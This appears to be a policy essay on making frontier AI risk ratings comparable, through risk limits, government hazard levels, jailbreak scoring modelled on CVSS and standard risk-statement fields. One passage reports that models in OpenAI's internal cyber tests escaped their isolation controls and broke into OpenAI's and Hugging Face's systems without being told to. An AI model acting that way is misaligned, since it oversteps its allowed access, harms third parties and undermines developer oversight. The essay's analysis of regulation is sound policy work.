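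| US rocket launches | Harm from debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 | Per launch |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000; acceptable at 1 in 1 million | Per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Per year |

Between the two nuclear limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. AI regulators could use the same structure, with an upper limit above which a model could not be released and a lower limit below which developers would not have to reduce the risk further.

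One way to stop a company from splitting a risk into small pieces is to limit the total, as US regulators did for rockets. They used to allow 30 in a million for each of the three dangers, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total. This allows roughly the same risk, but a company gains nothing by redrawing the categories.

Copying a number from another industry would be harder than copying the structure. The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap may reflect what each limit covers, since a national transport system creates more opportunities for accidents than one tunnel. A limit for AI could similarly cover one model or all of them. If regulators applied the British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year to all frontier models together, and 50 equally risky models were in use, each model's limit would be about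 1 in 500,000 per year.

Koessler and colleagues think the biggest obstacle is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A risk limit also gives companies an incentive to make low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate experts about each stage of an attack, so that no single expert controls the final figure.

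They conclude that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a limit could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically blocking a release. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it still allows the undefined judgment that makes current ratings hard to check. A company should at least have to publish its reasons for proceeding above a limit.

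Someone also has to choose the number, which means deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers. In November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the regulation of AI in *Guardrails for growth*. The first section of that list is "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

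A law that required "risk thresholds" would have to define the term. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as quantitative levels of unacceptable risk, "such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome". Under that wording, a severity cut-off alone might qualify.

### Government hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November with no named author, would have the government define the levels. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched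 its risk.

The proposal is modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, which work differently. The Department of Energy classifies a nuclear facility by how far the effects of an accident could reach, often by comparing the amount of radioactive material on site with fixed thresholds. Biosafety levels describe the precautions a laboratory needs for the microbes it handles. The numbering also runs in opposite directions, since Category 1 is for the most dangerous nuclear facilities and Biosafety Level 1 is for the least dangerous microbes.

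Neither label states a probability, so an AI scale built the same way would rank hazards without showing how likely they were to cause harm. It would still be a large improvement in one respect, because "Level 3" would mean the same thing and come with the same safeguards at every company.

Measurement would be the difficult part, because a tester can miss something that a model is able to do, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium. A company can also give millions of people access to a model overnight, while a facility's radioactive material stays in one place. The levels would need to account for how a model is released. Otherwise, the same model could have too much protection in a laboratory and too little once it is public.

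Anyone testing the levels against real incidents would have to choose what the levels measure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident would probably fall below the lowest level of a damage scale that starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion, but it would rank much higher on a scale of what models can do against their developer's wishes.

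### A published conversion table

A conversion table wouldn't require a new law or an agreement between companies. NIST, a national AI institute or a university could publish one. Anterola and colleagues have made a start for cyberattacks by setting the companies' wording side by side and recording whether each threshold depends on capability or harm, and whether it has a baseline.

Few levels are equivalent, so each entry would have to state whether one level implies another, in one direction only. For example, any single attack above OpenAI's older cut-off for deaths is also above its newer one, but an attack above the newer cut-off may not be above the older one. An entry should therefore be recorded as "yes", "no" or "unknown".

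Comparing each of 12 policies with every other would take 132 entries, counting each direction separately. Describing every policy in the same reference terms, such as deaths in a single incident, would take 12 descriptions and let a reader compare any two policies. Each description would need a version and a date.

A table can't include information that the original documents leave out. Most of the likelihood column would be blank, as it is for the three largest developers today. Publishing the table might embarrass companies into filling the blanks, but nothing would require them to.

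### Scoring jailbreaks and software flaws

The AI industry has begun to build a shared score for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to provide help that it should refuse. The Frontier Model Forum proposed the system in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. It is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

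Competing companies use the same scale, CVSS, to rate the severity of software flaws. An analyst chooses levels for features of a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data they could read. A formula converts those levels into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is "critical". A published score normally comes with a short code that lists the analyst's choices, so someone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

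Analysts often rate the same flaw differently, however. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than in the main study. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful.

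*Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring et al., Carnegie Mellon University, 2018) argues that the CVSS formula has no formal or empirical justification. It also objects that people use the score to measure risk, although its designers meant it to measure technical severity. A flaw can score 9.8 even if no one ever tries to exploit it. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, also publishes a separate score for the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

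The jailbreak system could repeat the confusion between severity and risk, because its total combines capability gain, which mainly affects severity, with ease of deployment, which mainly affects likelihood. A jailbreak that gives expert attackers a lot of help could get the same total as one that gives beginners a little, so companies should publish the three grades separately. They should also name the model, because the same jailbreak unlocks more in a more capable one. Before relying on the scores, the Forum could ask staff at several companies to rate the same 50 jailbreaks independently and publish how often they agreed.

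A jailbreak score also covers only one weakness in one safeguard. It doesn't measure how many people would use the jailbreak or how much harm they would do, so it can only be one input to an estimate of residual risk.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and California could settle

OpenAI favors "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability at frontier companies. It wants governments to adopt safeguards that already have broad support, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. These principles determine how often to revise a scale, but not what its levels should be.

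Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The Department of Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The bill would extend the severity cut-off in the state laws to the whole country, which would make severity easier to compare, but companies could still disagree about how likely such a harm has to be before it matters.

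California may be able to do more without a new law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance nationally and abroad. One such choice is the format of the documents the state receives. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If the office provided a form with separate boxes for probability, period and baseline, it would learn which companies had estimates to enter.

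### Objections to a common scale

**False precision.** Mistaking a guess for a measurement matters most when the estimate is close to the limit. The cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues implies about 0.0026 or 0.04 incidents a year that each cost over $1 billion, depending on one assumption. Both figures are far above a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, so the uncertainty would not affect the decision. A limit of 1 in 100 per year would fall between them, so the decision would depend on a guess. Publishing ranges would let readers see whether the uncertainty could change the decision.

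**Fixing a scale too early.** In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that don't yet exist. The missing pieces include ways to evaluate severe risks, metrics for loss of control and for AI that improves itself, and a supply of certified assessors. The Institute expects these to take several years to build, so the six-month deadline for government hazard levels looks optimistic.

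This argument works better against fixed levels than against fixed units. A scale can require a time period for every probability without anyone knowing how dangerous AI will be in 2030. Levels can change as long as each rating is labelled with the version of the scale used, as CVSS scores are. A number written into a statute is the bigger danger, because legislators rarely revisit one, and California's yearly review of SB 53 doesn't cover the law's severity cut-off.

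Companies that now exceed a common minimum might stop doing so once they can say they meet the official standard. Suppose five models would each cause $100 million of expected harm a year without safeguards, and their companies' safeguards now prevent 50%, 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% of that harm. The table shows the total expected harm that would remain under two possible minimums.

| Minimum share of harm prevented | Stricter companies keep their safeguards | Stricter companies drop to the minimum |
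| --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum | $116 million | Not applicable |
| 70% | $86 million | $150 million |
| 90% | $36 million | $50 million |

A floor of 90% reduces the total even if every company does only the minimum, but a floor of 70% could make things worse. The objection is therefore strongest against a low floor, which companies would accept most readily.

A minimum standard can also prevent governments from setting stricter rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and for states to keep the right to go further. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from enforcing many of their own rules. If the federal standard proved too weak, no state could make up for it.

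### The minimum fields for a convertible risk statement

Companies could make their ratings convertible just by stating the same facts about each estimate, without agreeing on a limit, a set of levels or a price per death. Koessler and colleagues list several choices that anyone setting a risk limit has to make, and most of them apply equally to stating a risk.

A risk statement has to specify the period it covers. A 12-month period suits yearly reporting but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The statement also has to specify the area it covers. American nuclear regulators count individuals within one mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles, but harm from an AI model can happen anywhere. Finally, the statement has to specify which effects count, for example whether it includes only attacks in which someone used the model or also indirect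 effects such as lost jobs.

A single probability of "severe harm" can't be converted into a probability for a different severity cut-off. Safety engineers in other industries solve this with a graph that shows how often they expect an accident to kill at least a given number of people. An AI company could do the same with estimates for two or three severity cut-offs. The example below is invented.

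| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Harm and unit | Deaths, excluding injuries |
| Incident or total | A single incident |
| Likelihood at two or more sizes | More than 50 deaths: 0.4% (range 0.1% to 1%). More than 1,000 deaths: 0.05% (range 0.005% to 0.2%) |
| Period and coverage | 12 months, one model, harm anywhere in the world |
| Causal link | Attacks in which someone used the model; no indirect effects |
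| Baseline | Tools available on January 1, 2026, without this model: 0.3% and 0.04% |
| Actor | Criminals and terrorists, excluding states |
| Release condition | Public access through the company's servers |
| Safeguards | In place, including misuse filters and account monitoring |
| Evidence | Estimates from 12 outside experts, informed by two simulated attacks |
| Source | Policy version 4.1, assessment of March 3, 2026 |

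With these fields, a reader who uses a cut-off of 100 deaths knows the company's best estimate must be between 0.05% and 0.4% a year. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points for incidents with more than 50 deaths and 0.01 percentage points for those with more than 1,000. If a company can't fill in a field, it should write "unknown" so nobody mistakes a missing estimate for a low one.
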